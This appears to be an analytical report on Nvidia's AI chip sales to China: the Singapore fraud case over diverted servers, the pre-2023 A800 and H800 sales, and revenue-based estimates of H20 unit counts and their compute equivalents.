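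The main accusation is that the defendants lied to their suppliers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, July 2026). The controller of Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

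There are also charges of money laundering. The police allege that Aperia's chief executive put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million. They have prohibited its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

The most recent charges give a better idea of the scale. On 13 November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from an Aperia company in 41 transactions. The police said that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) valued the purchases at more than US$100 million and dated them to between May 2024 and February 2025.

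Those charges brought the total to five people and six companies. The Singapore authorities have also investigated a former controller of the cloud company Megaspeed. The case against the first defendants had not reached a verdict by July, when Alkhatib reported that Aperia's chief executive and its three companies would contest every charge. Their lawyers said the transactions had involved suppliers and customers in several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to consider changing regulations. The Edge Singapore noted that prosecutors had not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing.

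Even convictions might not establish that the chips reached China. Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, as the trade minister told parliament. The fraud charges concern what the defendants told their suppliers, so prosecutors could prove that Aperia was not the end user without proving who was.

The number of GPUs is also uncertain. The police statements of April and July 2026 do not specify the number or model of the chips. If each of the 917 servers held eight GPUs, a common arrangement for AI servers, there would be about 7,300.

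The alleged sales may not have affected the 22% figure, so the case does not prove that the suspicions about it were right. Aperia was an indirect customer, so the effect on the figure depended on where Nvidia had invoiced the server manufacturers. The supplier that the police named in April was the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V., a Dell subsidiary. Revenue from the GPUs would have counted toward Singapore if Nvidia had invoiced Dell there, but toward the United States if it had invoiced Dell in Texas, even if the servers then went from Singapore to Malaysia.

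The case is also compatible with the government's statement that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue involved physical delivery to Singapore. Nvidia could have shipped the GPUs to a factory in another country, and the manufacturer could then have sent the finished servers to Singapore. Nvidia itself would then have delivered none of these GPUs to Singapore. If Nvidia did deliver them there, the limit of $351 million for a single quarter still exceeds the total value of the servers, which was somewhat more than $100 million over about nine months of purchases.

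### Whether the share could have revealed diversion

If smugglers had obtained 10,000 GPUs at $25,000 each in the October 2024 quarter, and Nvidia had billed all $250 million to Singapore, removing those sales would lower Singapore's share of revenue from 21.9% to 21.4%. The share fell to about 16% in the following quarter, a drop roughly ten times as large.

A smuggling operation big enough to matter to a Chinese AI company could therefore begin or end without visibly changing the share. A few large US customers could change it much more by receiving their invoices somewhere else. The 22% was good evidence that Nvidia's customers had centralised their invoicing in Singapore, but very weak evidence that chips were going to China. It was equally weak evidence that no chips were going there, since the alleged fraud involving 917 servers took place during the same period and would have been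 just as hard to see in the figures.

The Singapore line disappeared from the table altogether when Nvidia switched to headquarters locations in late 2025.

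## The A800 and H800: China sales before the October 2023 rule

Chinese companies also made large purchases from Nvidia that were billed to China. Nvidia's remarks make it possible to estimate how much of its reported China revenue in 2022 and 2023 came from AI chips.

The first of those remarks came on 31 August 2022, when Nvidia disclosed in a Form 8-K that the first export rule now required it to have a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales, a figure that covered a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). That is about 10% of the $3.83 billion of Data Center revenue that Nvidia later reported for the quarter to October 2022.

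In its *Earnings Call Transcript* for that quarter, Nvidia said the effect of the rule was "largely offset by sales of alternative products into China". It isn't clear which products these were, since Data Center Dynamics dated the first A800 sales to November, after the quarter had closed.

In Nvidia's regional table, revenue billed to China fell to $1.15 billion in the October 2022 quarter, from an average of $1.84 billion in the two quarters before. A slump in gaming, rather than the October 2022 export rule, probably explains most of this drop of almost $700 million. The China figure includes gaming products, and Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue fell from an average of $2.83 billion to $1.57 billion over the same period, while Data Center revenue hardly moved.

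Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that the US government had allowed Nvidia to keep fulfilling A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. For a year, Nvidia could lawfully ship chips through Hong Kong that it could not sell to Chinese customers without a licence. The table counts Hong Kong as part of China, but these chips added to the China line only if the invoice address was there too.

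### How Nvidia stayed under the limit

The licence requirement covered the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that reached both a threshold for peak performance and a threshold for the speed at which chips exchange data, according to the 8-K text reproduced in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (Mejia, 2022). Both thresholds were roughly at the level of the A100.

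Nvidia therefore reduced the data speed and left the performance unchanged. GPUs in a server exchange data over a connection called NVLink, which runs at 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 and 400 on the A800. Lenovo Press, which publishes Lenovo's server documentation, described this as the only difference between the two chips. A model small enough for one GPU should run equally fast on either. Training a large model across many GPUs takes longer on A800s because the chips spend more time waiting for data from each other.

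The H800 was a similar modification of the H100. Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had cut the interconnect speed by about half. Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences, but confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the chip.

Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips fairly close to the best Nvidia sold. Data-centre revenue from China in this period therefore represents more computing power than the same revenue would if customers had paid similar prices for much weaker chips.

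### Turning percentages into dollars

The October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. In the finance chief's commentary in its *Form 8-K* (2023), published on 21 November, Nvidia estimated that sales to "China and other affected destinations" had "consistently contributed approximately 20-25% of Data Center revenue" over the past few quarters. The estimate covered only products that now needed a licence.

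Multiplying those percentages by Data Center revenue gives a range for each quarter of fiscal 2024 before the rule took effect.

| Quarter to | Data Center revenue | 20–25% of it | Billed to China, all products | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $4.28bn | $0.86bn to $1.07bn | $1.59bn | $0.52bn to $0.73bn |
| July 2023 | $10.32bn | $2.06bn to $2.58bn | $2.74bn | $0.16bn to $0.68bn |
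| October 2023 | $14.51bn | $2.90bn to $3.63bn | $4.03bn | $0.40bn to $1.13bn |

For the October quarter, the overlap formula alone puts Data Center revenue within the China line between $0.42 billion and $4.03 billion. Nvidia's percentage gives a much narrower range, but it includes other countries. Over the three quarters, that percentage implies revenue of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion. Visible Alpha, a financial data company, similarly estimated the exposure at about $6–7 billion.

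In February 2024, Kress, the finance chief, said that China now made up a "mid-single-digit percentage" of Data Center revenue, and suggested a similar share for the following quarter, Fortune (2024) reported. If that means 4% to 6%, data-centre sales to China were $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion in the quarter to January 2024. Those sales can't lawfully have included new shipments of A800s or H800s, because Nvidia had received no licences for them. Nvidia had begun shipping replacement chips in small volumes, and the rest was presumably networking equipment and other products that the rule didn't cover.

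Fortune compared the new percentage with an earlier China share of "as much as a quarter". This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the earlier figure also covered other destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

A fairer comparison is possible because Nvidia later disclosed that China's share of Data Center revenue was 14% for the whole of fiscal 2024. Taking 5% for the January quarter, China's share of the first nine months was

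(0.14 × $47.53 billion − 0.05 × $18.40 billion) ÷ $29.12 billion ≈ 20%.

Allowing for rounding and the vagueness of "mid-single-digit", China's share was between about 18% and 21%, or $5.3 billion to $6.2 billion, before it fell to roughly 5%.

China's share of Nvidia's Data Center revenue fell from 19% in fiscal 2023 to 14% in fiscal 2024, but sales there rose from about $2.9 billion to $6.7 billion because Nvidia's worldwide Data Center revenue more than tripled. Someone following only the percentage might have concluded that fewer chips were reaching China, even though Chinese companies had more than doubled their spending on them.

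### Why the China line was higher

The most obvious reason the figures in the table differ is that the China line covers more than data-centre products. Subtracting the China-only estimate of data-centre sales from the $8.36 billion billed to China over the nine months leaves $2.2 billion to $3.0 billion, which would be 23% to 31% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside Data Center. That share is plausible for such a large market. Networking equipment widens the gap further, because it counts as Data Center revenue but was not among the products that Nvidia listed as needing a licence.

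Sales to the other destinations, such as Saudi Arabia, have the opposite effect. They raise the 20–25% figure but not the China line, which shrinks the difference. This may be why the difference for the July 2023 quarter looks too small. If China had accounted for one-fourth of Nvidia's revenue outside Data Center that quarter, those products would have brought in $0.8 billion, more than the top of the range for the difference.

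Invoices addressed to other places could have the same effect. Nvidia did not define "sales to" a destination in the November commentary. If it meant where it shipped the chips, A800s that it billed to Singapore but shipped to Shanghai would count towards the 20–25% but not towards the China line.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies were billed outside China for some orders. When Nvidia later recast fiscal 2024 revenue by headquarters location, customers based in China accounted for $12.33 billion. If revenue by headquarters had equalled revenue by billing location in the first nine months, the remaining $3.97 billion would have had to come in the January quarter, just after the rule had cut data-centre sales to China to about $1 billion. Billing outside China seems a much likelier explanation, though Chinese companies may have bought part of that hardware for use or resale in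 other countries.

Nvidia's wording leaves a smaller uncertainty about whether the total includes the RTX 4090, a gaming card that was also on the list of products needing a licence. It probably doesn't, because Nvidia expressed the total as a share of Data Center revenue.

### The $5 billion of orders

None of these figures is a count of chips. The Financial Times gave an early estimate in August 2023, when it reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders worth $5 billion. According to Malay Mail (2023), $1 billion of this was for about 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, which implies about $10,000 each. The other $4 billion was for GPUs to be delivered in 2024.

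The four companies' $5 billion in orders may have covered fewer than the 500,000 chips implied by a price of $10,000 each. The count of 100,000 chips applied only to the first $1 billion, and the rest might have included H800s at a higher price. At an assumed $20,000 each, the remaining $4 billion would buy 200,000 chips instead of 400,000. TechPowerUp (2023) put the H800 at around $10,000 too, which is hard to believe for a modified version of Nvidia's newest and most powerful chip.

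Nvidia responded to the report in general terms, telling Yicai that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (*Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

Nvidia's later disclosures are consistent with the 2023 part of the report but are only weak evidence for it. Data-centre sales to China were at least $5.3 billion in the nine months to October, so the A800 order could have been half or twice the reported size and still fit the published figures. The four companies had probably ordered other Nvidia chips too. TechPowerUp relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance alone had placed $1 billion of orders by that point in 2023, for a mix of A100s and H800s.

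The 2024 part of the orders can't have gone to plan if they were for A800s and H800s, because both chips needed a licence from 23 October 2023. Kress's forecast for the quarter to April 2024 also suggests this, as it works out to $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion of data-centre sales to China across all customers and products. Nvidia might have delivered some of the chips early, before the rule, and the companies might have switched part of the order to the H20. Li (2024) reports in *Intensely Competitive China Market Contributes a Lot to Our Revenue* that by August 2024 Kress was saying data-centre revenue in China had grown from the previous quarter, though its share remained below the level before the controls. Nvidia's accounts don't link revenue to particular orders, so they can't show how much of the $4 billion the companies eventually spent.

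### Buying ahead of a rule

Orders placed a year ahead may reflect stockpiling. Suppose a company needs 10,000 A800s a quarter, at $10,000 each, and expects a new rule to stop sales after the second quarter. It might buy three quarters' supply at once, for $300 million.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady buying, no rule | $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m | $400m |
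| Buying ahead of the rule | $100m | $300m | $0 | $0 | $400m |

The company ends the year with 40,000 chips in both cases. An analyst who treated the second quarter as typical would estimate annual sales of $1.2 billion, three times the true figure. Stockpiling does make the rule less effective, however, because the company would have had only 20,000 chips if it had kept to its usual orders until sales stopped.

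Multiplying one quarter's sales by four would be the same mistake with the real figures. The October 2023 quarter's $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion would become $11.6 billion to $14.5 billion a year, but data-centre sales to China in all of fiscal 2024 were about $6.7 billion. The October figure also includes other destinations, but that explains little of the difference.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies were stockpiling chips on a large scale in 2023. Revenue billed to China rose from $1.59 billion to $4.03 billion in two quarters, which is consistent with stockpiling. But its share of Nvidia's total revenue went from 22% to 20% and back to 22%, so customers elsewhere were increasing their purchases about as fast. Chips were also scarce, which limited how much anyone could stockpile.

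The rule left little time for a last-minute rush of sales. The US announced it on 17 October and applied it to the A800 and H800 with immediate effect on 23 October, six days before Nvidia's quarter closed. Nvidia told investors that the rule had no "meaningful impact" on that quarter's revenue, partly because customers in other countries provided enough demand.

The fall in sales after the rule doesn't help to identify stockpiling either, since the licence requirement would have caused it anyway.

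## From revenue to chip counts: H20 sales in 2024 and early 2025

From February 2024 until the licence requirement of April 2025, the H20 was Nvidia's main AI chip for Chinese customers. Nvidia hasn't published how many it sold in that time, so analysts have mostly estimated the number by dividing revenue by a price per chip.

The H20 computes slowly but has fast memory. US export officials score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. TechPowerUp put the H20's score at 2,368, less than half that of Huawei's competing Ascend 910B. But the H20 has higher memory bandwidth, so it reads data from memory faster, and SemiAnalysis judged that this made it the better chip in practice.

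### The conversion formula

The usual calculation is

units = R × s ÷ p,

where R is Nvidia's revenue from China, s is the fraction of that revenue that came from H20s, and p is the average amount Nvidia received per chip.

Nvidia publishes R to the nearest million dollars, but analysts have to estimate s and p. Overestimating the share by 20% makes the count 20% too high, while overestimating the price by 20% makes it 17% too low. The formula also assumes that R includes revenue from every H20 that went to China, which may not be true on either basis.

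#### The share from H20s

In fiscal 2025, which ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025, Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to China. The overlap formula puts the Data Center portion between $1.8 billion and $17.1 billion. The minimum for computing products alone is zero, so the two tables don't prove that Nvidia sold any H20s in China. Any estimate of the share needs an outside assumption about how much Chinese customers spent on everything else.

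Gaming is the largest of the other categories that Nvidia could sell freely in China. It brought in $11.35 billion worldwide in fiscal 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* reported that shipments of gaming GPUs to China were increasing. Networking brought in $12.99 billion worldwide, though Chinese customers probably bought a smaller share of it. Automotive products would make up only a tenth of the China line even if Chinese carmakers had bought all $1.69 billion of them.

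The previous year's figures suggest that China accounted for roughly 23% to 31% of Nvidia's revenue outside Data Center. In fiscal 2025 that revenue was $15.3 billion, and 25% of it is $3.8 billion. If Chinese customers also bought 10% of the networking equipment, that adds $1.3 billion. The two amounts total 30% of the revenue billed to China, which leaves 70% for H20s.

Reasonable changes to the two assumptions move the share by about ten percentage points in either direction. It falls to 60% if China accounted for 30% of revenue outside Data Center and 17% of networking revenue, and rises to 80% if the figures were 18% and 5%. All of these shares may be slightly too high. The H20 was the most powerful of three chips that Nvidia had developed for China, according to Fortune (2025), and the formula counts any revenue from the other two as H20 revenue.

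#### The price

In early 2024, Nvidia's distributors in China were expected to charge $12,000 to $15,000 per H20, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*, which drew on a Reuters report. Distributors were also offering servers with eight H20s for 1.4 million yuan. At the article's exchange rate, that is about $197,000, or $24,600 per chip.

Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the higher figure, the server price, would undercount the chips, giving about half as many as dividing by $12,500. The server price also covers ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking parts, as well as the manufacturer's and distributor's margins, and most of that extra money never reaches Nvidia.

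Nvidia sells some complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip a little. In its *Methodology* for estimating chip sales, the research organisation Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia had packaged itself made up 20% of its data-centre revenue, and infers that parts other than GPUs accounted for less than 10%. The estimate is for H100 servers, and the proportion for H20s could be different.

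The $12,000 to $15,000 price per chip is what distributors charged, but the formula should use what Nvidia received. If distributors added 10%, Nvidia's price was about $10,900 to $13,600. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia cut H20 prices after the launch, partly because supply was plentiful. Large buyers such as Tencent and ByteDance may have negotiated further discounts. Epoch AI allows for some of this by using $10,000 to $15,000 per chip for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025.

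#### The year

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 matches calendar 2024 to within four weeks, so an estimate for one is a fair estimate for the other, but the numbering still causes mistakes. Fortune compared the roughly $12 billion that analysts thought Nvidia had earned from H20s in 2024 with "annual revenue of $60.922 billion", which would make the H20 about 20% of the company's business. But that was the revenue for fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024, before the H20 went on sale. The $12 billion is about 9% of fiscal 2025 revenue, which was $130.5 billion. Fortune published its article the day before Nvidia filed its fiscal 2025 report, so the older total was the latest full-year figure it could have used.

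Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not line up with calendar quarters, so Epoch AI converts them in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate. This causes little error for most chips, but it is a problem for H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025. The last 27 of that quarter's 91 days fell in the second calendar quarter. A constant rate would assign 30% of the quarter's H20 sales to those days, although Nvidia learned of the licence requirement on 9 April.

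### Fiscal 2025 on both bases

These inputs give three cases for fiscal 2025. The low case combines the smallest share with the highest price, and the high case does the reverse.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share from H20s | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Price per chip | $15,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| H20 revenue, from $17.1bn by billing location | $10.3bn | $12.0bn | $13.7bn |
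| **H20s, billing basis** | **684,000** | **958,000** | **1,369,000** |
| H20 revenue, from $25.0bn by headquarters location | $15.0bn | $17.5bn | $20.0bn |
| **H20s, headquarters basis** | **1,002,000** | **1,403,000** | **2,004,000** |

In the central case on the billing basis, the calculation is

$17.108 billion × 0.70 ÷ $12,500 ≈ 958,000 chips.

The high count is twice the low one. Price contributes more to that spread than share does, because the highest price is 1.5 times the lowest, compared with 1.33 times for share. Each extreme requires two assumptions to be wrong in ways that push the count in the same direction, so the true number is more likely to be in the middle.

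The lower half of the table uses the recast figure for China. Nvidia later restated its fiscal 2025 revenue by headquarters location, which it considered a better picture of where its business came from, and this raised revenue from China to $25.0 billion. With the same shares and prices, every chip count rises by 46%. In the central case, this adds 445,000 H20s to the estimate, but the increase comes from reclassifying revenue and doesn't require Nvidia to have made or sold more chips.

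The true number need not lie between the two central counts, because the extra $7.9 billion comes from orders invoiced to Chinese companies outside China and may have a very different product mix from the rest of the revenue. The H20 share therefore has to be re-estimated for the new basis, using a quarter in which Nvidia disclosed H20 revenue directly.

### The quarter to April 2025

Nvidia's figure of $4.6 billion for H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, which is also in its results announcement, Nvidia (2025), allows a simpler calculation. With H20 revenue known, the formula no longer needs R or s, and only the price is uncertain:

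$4.6 billion ÷ $15,000 ≈ 307,000 chips

$4.6 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 383,000 chips.

The top of that price range is probably too high for 2025, because Nvidia had cut prices. Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $10,000 to $13,000 gives 354,000 to 460,000 chips. A count somewhat under 400,000 fits both ranges.

The evidence of where these chips went is also unusually good. Nvidia (2026) reported that it had shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to April 2026, "compared with $4.6 billion" in the same quarter of 2025. That figure covers shipments to China, whereas the original figure covered H20 sales to all customers. Since the two match, nearly all of the H20s sold that quarter must have gone to China, allowing for rounding.

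The quarter also makes it possible to calculate the share from H20s on each basis.

| Basis | China revenue, quarter to April 2025 | H20 sales as a fraction of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing location | $5.52bn | 83% |
| Headquarters location | $9.66bn | 48% |

These fractions assume that Nvidia counted all H20 revenue as China revenue, both by billing location and by customer headquarters. Nvidia has not confirmed either. If the assumption holds, H20s made up most of the revenue billed to China but less than half of the revenue from companies based there.

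Applying the new shares to fiscal 2025 at $12,500 per chip gives about 1.14 million H20s on the billing basis and 954,000 on the headquarters basis. The headquarters count was 46% higher than the billing count when both used the same share, but it is now the lower of the two, and the gap is much smaller. Most of the earlier gap therefore came from using one share for both.

The 83% and 48% are probably too high for fiscal 2025 as a whole. Nvidia's Chinese distributors expected only small batches of the H20 in the first quarter of 2024, so the chip must have made up less of China revenue early in the year. But by early 2025, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders because of demand for DeepSeek's models, Fortune reported, citing Reuters. Chinese companies also had a reason to hurry, since Reuters had reported in January that US officials were considering limits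 on H20 sales, according to its later article *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*.

Nvidia's figures for the quarter to April 2026 show the risk of applying an earlier H20 share of revenue to later quarters. Revenue from customers based in China was $4.55 billion. Assuming that 70% of this came from H20s at $12,500 each would give an estimate of 255,000 chips, but Nvidia says it shipped no H20s to China that quarter.

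### Published estimates

The most widely quoted count is about one million H20s for 2024. It dates back at least to a SemiAnalysis forecast of 4 July 2024, which Yicai's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion* (2024) reported the next day. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s at $12,000 to $13,000 each, for about $12 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* reported the same forecast, citing the Financial Times, and added that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to sell about 550,000 Ascend 910Bs.

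SemiAnalysis forecast the number of chips and multiplied it by a price to get the revenue, which is the reverse of the formula. The $12 billion revenue figure is therefore not evidence for the estimate of a million chips. It was also a forecast made when the year was only half over.

In early 2025, Reuters reported that unnamed analysts estimated Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024 and earned more than $12 billion from them. These figures match the SemiAnalysis forecast. The analysts may have done fresh work, but they may also have repeated or lightly updated that forecast. Without knowing their method, it would be unwise to count the two reports as independent.

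The central case for fiscal 2025, with $12.0 billion of revenue and 958,000 chips, is very close to that estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because a share of 65% or 75% would have been as reasonable as 70%. Still, the calculation shows that the revenue billed to China could cover a million H20s and leave a believable amount for other products.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China newsletter ChinaTalk, used Epoch AI's data to put Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s. That is much higher than the one-million figure, but it runs to April 2025 and so includes a quarter that the one-million figure leaves out.

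Epoch AI's published assumptions very nearly reproduce the total. Epoch assumes that H20s made up about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue, which was $102.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The midpoint prices (geometric means) are about $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025.

| Period | H20 revenue | Price | H20s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2025 | 13% × $102.2bn ≈ $13.3bn | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
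| Quarter to April 2025 | $4.6bn | $11,400 | 0.40 million |
| Total | $17.9bn | | 1.49 million |

For 2024, then, Epoch AI's estimate is only about 9% above the widely quoted million.

Epoch AI gives two reasons for the 13% figure in its notes. First, H20 sales of $4.6 billion in one quarter were 13% of that quarter's compute revenue. Second, China made up about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which matches the billing figure of $17.1 billion out of $130.5 billion. By headquarters location, China's share of the same year's revenue was 19%. Using 19% of compute revenue would raise the fiscal 2025 count from 1.09 million to about 1.6 million. Epoch AI's estimate therefore partly depends on the regional table, although the $4.6 billion quarter is a good reason to prefer 13%.

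Epoch AI has checked its wider model against Nvidia's own unit counts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Those errors are small for a method based on revenue and reported prices, but Huang's figures excluded China, so they don't test the H20 estimate.

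| Estimate | Date | Period | Main inputs | H20s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis, in Yicai | July 2024 | 2024, forecast | $12,000–13,000 per chip | More than 1 million |
| Unnamed analysts, in Reuters | Early 2025 | 2024 | More than $12bn of revenue | About 1 million |
| Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk | 2026 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 13% of compute revenue; $10,000–15,000 per chip, then $10,000–13,000 | About 1.5 million |

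Neither of the first two estimates came with a range in these reports. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for its estimates where it can, and most run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. An interval of that size around 1.5 million H20s would run from about 1.0 million to 2.2 million. Epoch AI leaves its figures unrounded because that makes sums slightly more accurate, but it warns against treating them as precise, so the last four digits of 1,495,352 are not meaningful.

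Other published numbers are harder to use. In December 2024, the analyst Claus Aasholm estimated that H20 sales were growing by 50% each quarter, and Tom's Hardware took his findings to mean that Nvidia was earning "tens of billions of dollars" from the chip. The growth rate is believable for the July and October quarters of 2024, when revenue billed to China grew by just under 50% each quarter, but that revenue barely rose in the quarter to January 2025. Even $20 billion of H20 sales in fiscal 2025 would exceed everything Nvidia billed to China that year, including gaming cards.

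The heise online article *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* noted that a million H20s was far more than a study had suggested at the end of 2024. The study put combined purchases by Chinese buyers, led by ByteDance and Tencent, at less than half a million Nvidia accelerators. Both counts could be right if the study covered only the largest buyers and smaller companies bought the rest, but then about half of all H20s would have gone to firms outside the study.

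The market research firm IDC gave a much larger figure, 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China, which Tom's Hardware reported as 55% of the market. IDC's count included cards other than H20s. At $12,000 each, 2.2 million cards would have cost $26.4 billion, more than Nvidia's China revenue in any fiscal year to January 2026 on either basis. Many of the cards must have been cheaper models or reached China through companies based elsewhere.

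### Checking the count against component supply

All of the revenue-based estimates depend on the price of a chip. They can be checked without a price by using component supplies to estimate how many chips Nvidia could have made. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the assembly process that joins the memory to the processor, and both were scarce in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate dataset on chip components collects estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could package 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, TSMC could have packaged about 312,000 wafers during 2024. Nvidia used about 53% of that capacity, or 167,000 wafers.

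Assume that each wafer yields 28 finished chips of the H20's size. A million H20s would then need

1,000,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 36,000 wafers,

which is about 21% of Nvidia's packaging. On Epoch AI's estimates, H20s brought in 13% of compute revenue but cost less than half as much as H100s, so they should have made up roughly a quarter of Nvidia's AI chips. The two proportions are close enough that a million H20s is believable. Five million would have needed more packaging than Nvidia had for all of its products.

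A calculation based on memory use gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about $8.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. If each H20 has 96 gigabytes, a million of them would have used $1.0 billion to $1.9 billion of that memory, or 11% to 23% of the total.

These checks can rule out a wildly wrong count, but they can't distinguish 800,000 H20s from 1.2 million over the whole year. TSMC's packaging capacity provides a tighter test for late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and three other chip designers used 98% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in the fourth quarter, when Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter. Another 350,000 would have needed 12,500 more wafers, about 12% of the quarter's capacity. Nvidia could have made them only if it had made fewer of its other chips, or if the capacity estimates were too low.

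The check is only partly independent. Epoch AI's component model uses chip volumes from the organisation's own sales estimates, so its finding that 98% of packaging capacity was in use depends on an assumed number of H20s. The capacity limit itself comes from industry reports and does not depend on Nvidia's revenue from China.

Timing also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so chips sold in January 2024 used packaging capacity from 2023. Nvidia also had unsold H20s when the licence requirement began in April 2025, so a count of chips made should be higher than a count of chips sold.

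### H100-equivalents for training and inference

A million H20s are much less useful than a million H100s for some purposes, so analysts often convert different chips into a common unit. Epoch AI calculates how many H100-equivalents a chip represents by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips to get the total.

Dividing the H20's score of 2,368 by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 can perform nearly seven times as many. ChinaTalk therefore converts its count of 1,495,352 H20s into 223,658 H100-equivalents, or about 0.15 per H20. At that ratio, the central count for fiscal 2025 is about 143,000 H100-equivalents, and the H20s sold in the quarter to April 2025 are equivalent to between 46,000 and 57,000 H100s.

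That ratio is a reasonable guide to training, in which a model learns by processing huge amounts of data. Training does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data that the chip reads from memory, so the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. Inference, the use of a finished model, is often different. To produce each new word of an answer, the chip has to read much of the model from memory but may do only a little arithmetic with what it reads. A chip with fast memory can then run inference as quickly as one that is far better at arithmetic.

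A simplified example shows how much this can change the ratio. Suppose that an H20 reads memory as fast as an H100 but takes 6.7 times as long to do the same arithmetic, and that each chip can do both at once. Each step then takes as long as the slower of the two activities.

| Task | Memory reading, either chip | Arithmetic, H100 | Arithmetic, H20 | Value of an H20 in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
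| Training | 1 ms | 10 ms | 67 ms | 0.15 |
| Inference for many users at once | 10 ms | 4 ms | 27 ms | 0.37 |
| Inference for few users | 10 ms | 1 ms | 6.7 ms | 1.0 |

With few users, the H20 and the H100 both spend most of their time waiting for memory, so the H100's extra computing power goes unused. Serving many users together favours the H100 because a chip can then do more calculations with each piece of the model it reads. Long prompts also favour the H100 because the chip can process many words at once.

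Assuming equal memory speed may understate the H20's performance. ChinaTalk describes the chip's memory bandwidth as "outsized" and considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, which would put the ratio above one. The ratio depends on the model, prompt length and number of users. A range from about 0.4 to slightly over 1 seems fair for many uses, but the lower end comes from the invented timings in the table.

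If each H20 counts as one H100 for inference, the same 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, compared with 224,000 for training. The choice of ratio changes the result by a factor of nearly seven, while varying the price and share together changed the fiscal 2025 chip count by a factor of two. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with H20s providing 8% of it. Counting each H20 as a full H100 and leaving the other chips' ratings unchanged would increase the total and raise the H20s' share to about 37%.

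The prices Chinese companies were willing to pay suggest that they valued more than processing power. At $12,500, an H20 cost about 60% more per point on the US processing score than an Ascend 910B, which cost about $16,900 and scored 5,120. Yet SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell nearly twice as many H20s as Huawei sold 910Bs. Nvidia's software and Huawei's limited production probably explain part of this. The H20's memory might too, especially once demand for DeepSeek's models had given Chinese companies a lot of inference to run.

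The same issue affects comparisons between the H20 and newer chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by the US think tank IFP, described the B30A, which Nvidia hoped to sell in China, as "more than 12 times as powerful as the H20". The size of that multiple suggests that it refers to arithmetic speed. If so, it is more relevant to training than to inference, where the B30A's advantage would also depend on how much faster its memory was.

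## The H20 write-down and what it says about unsold chips

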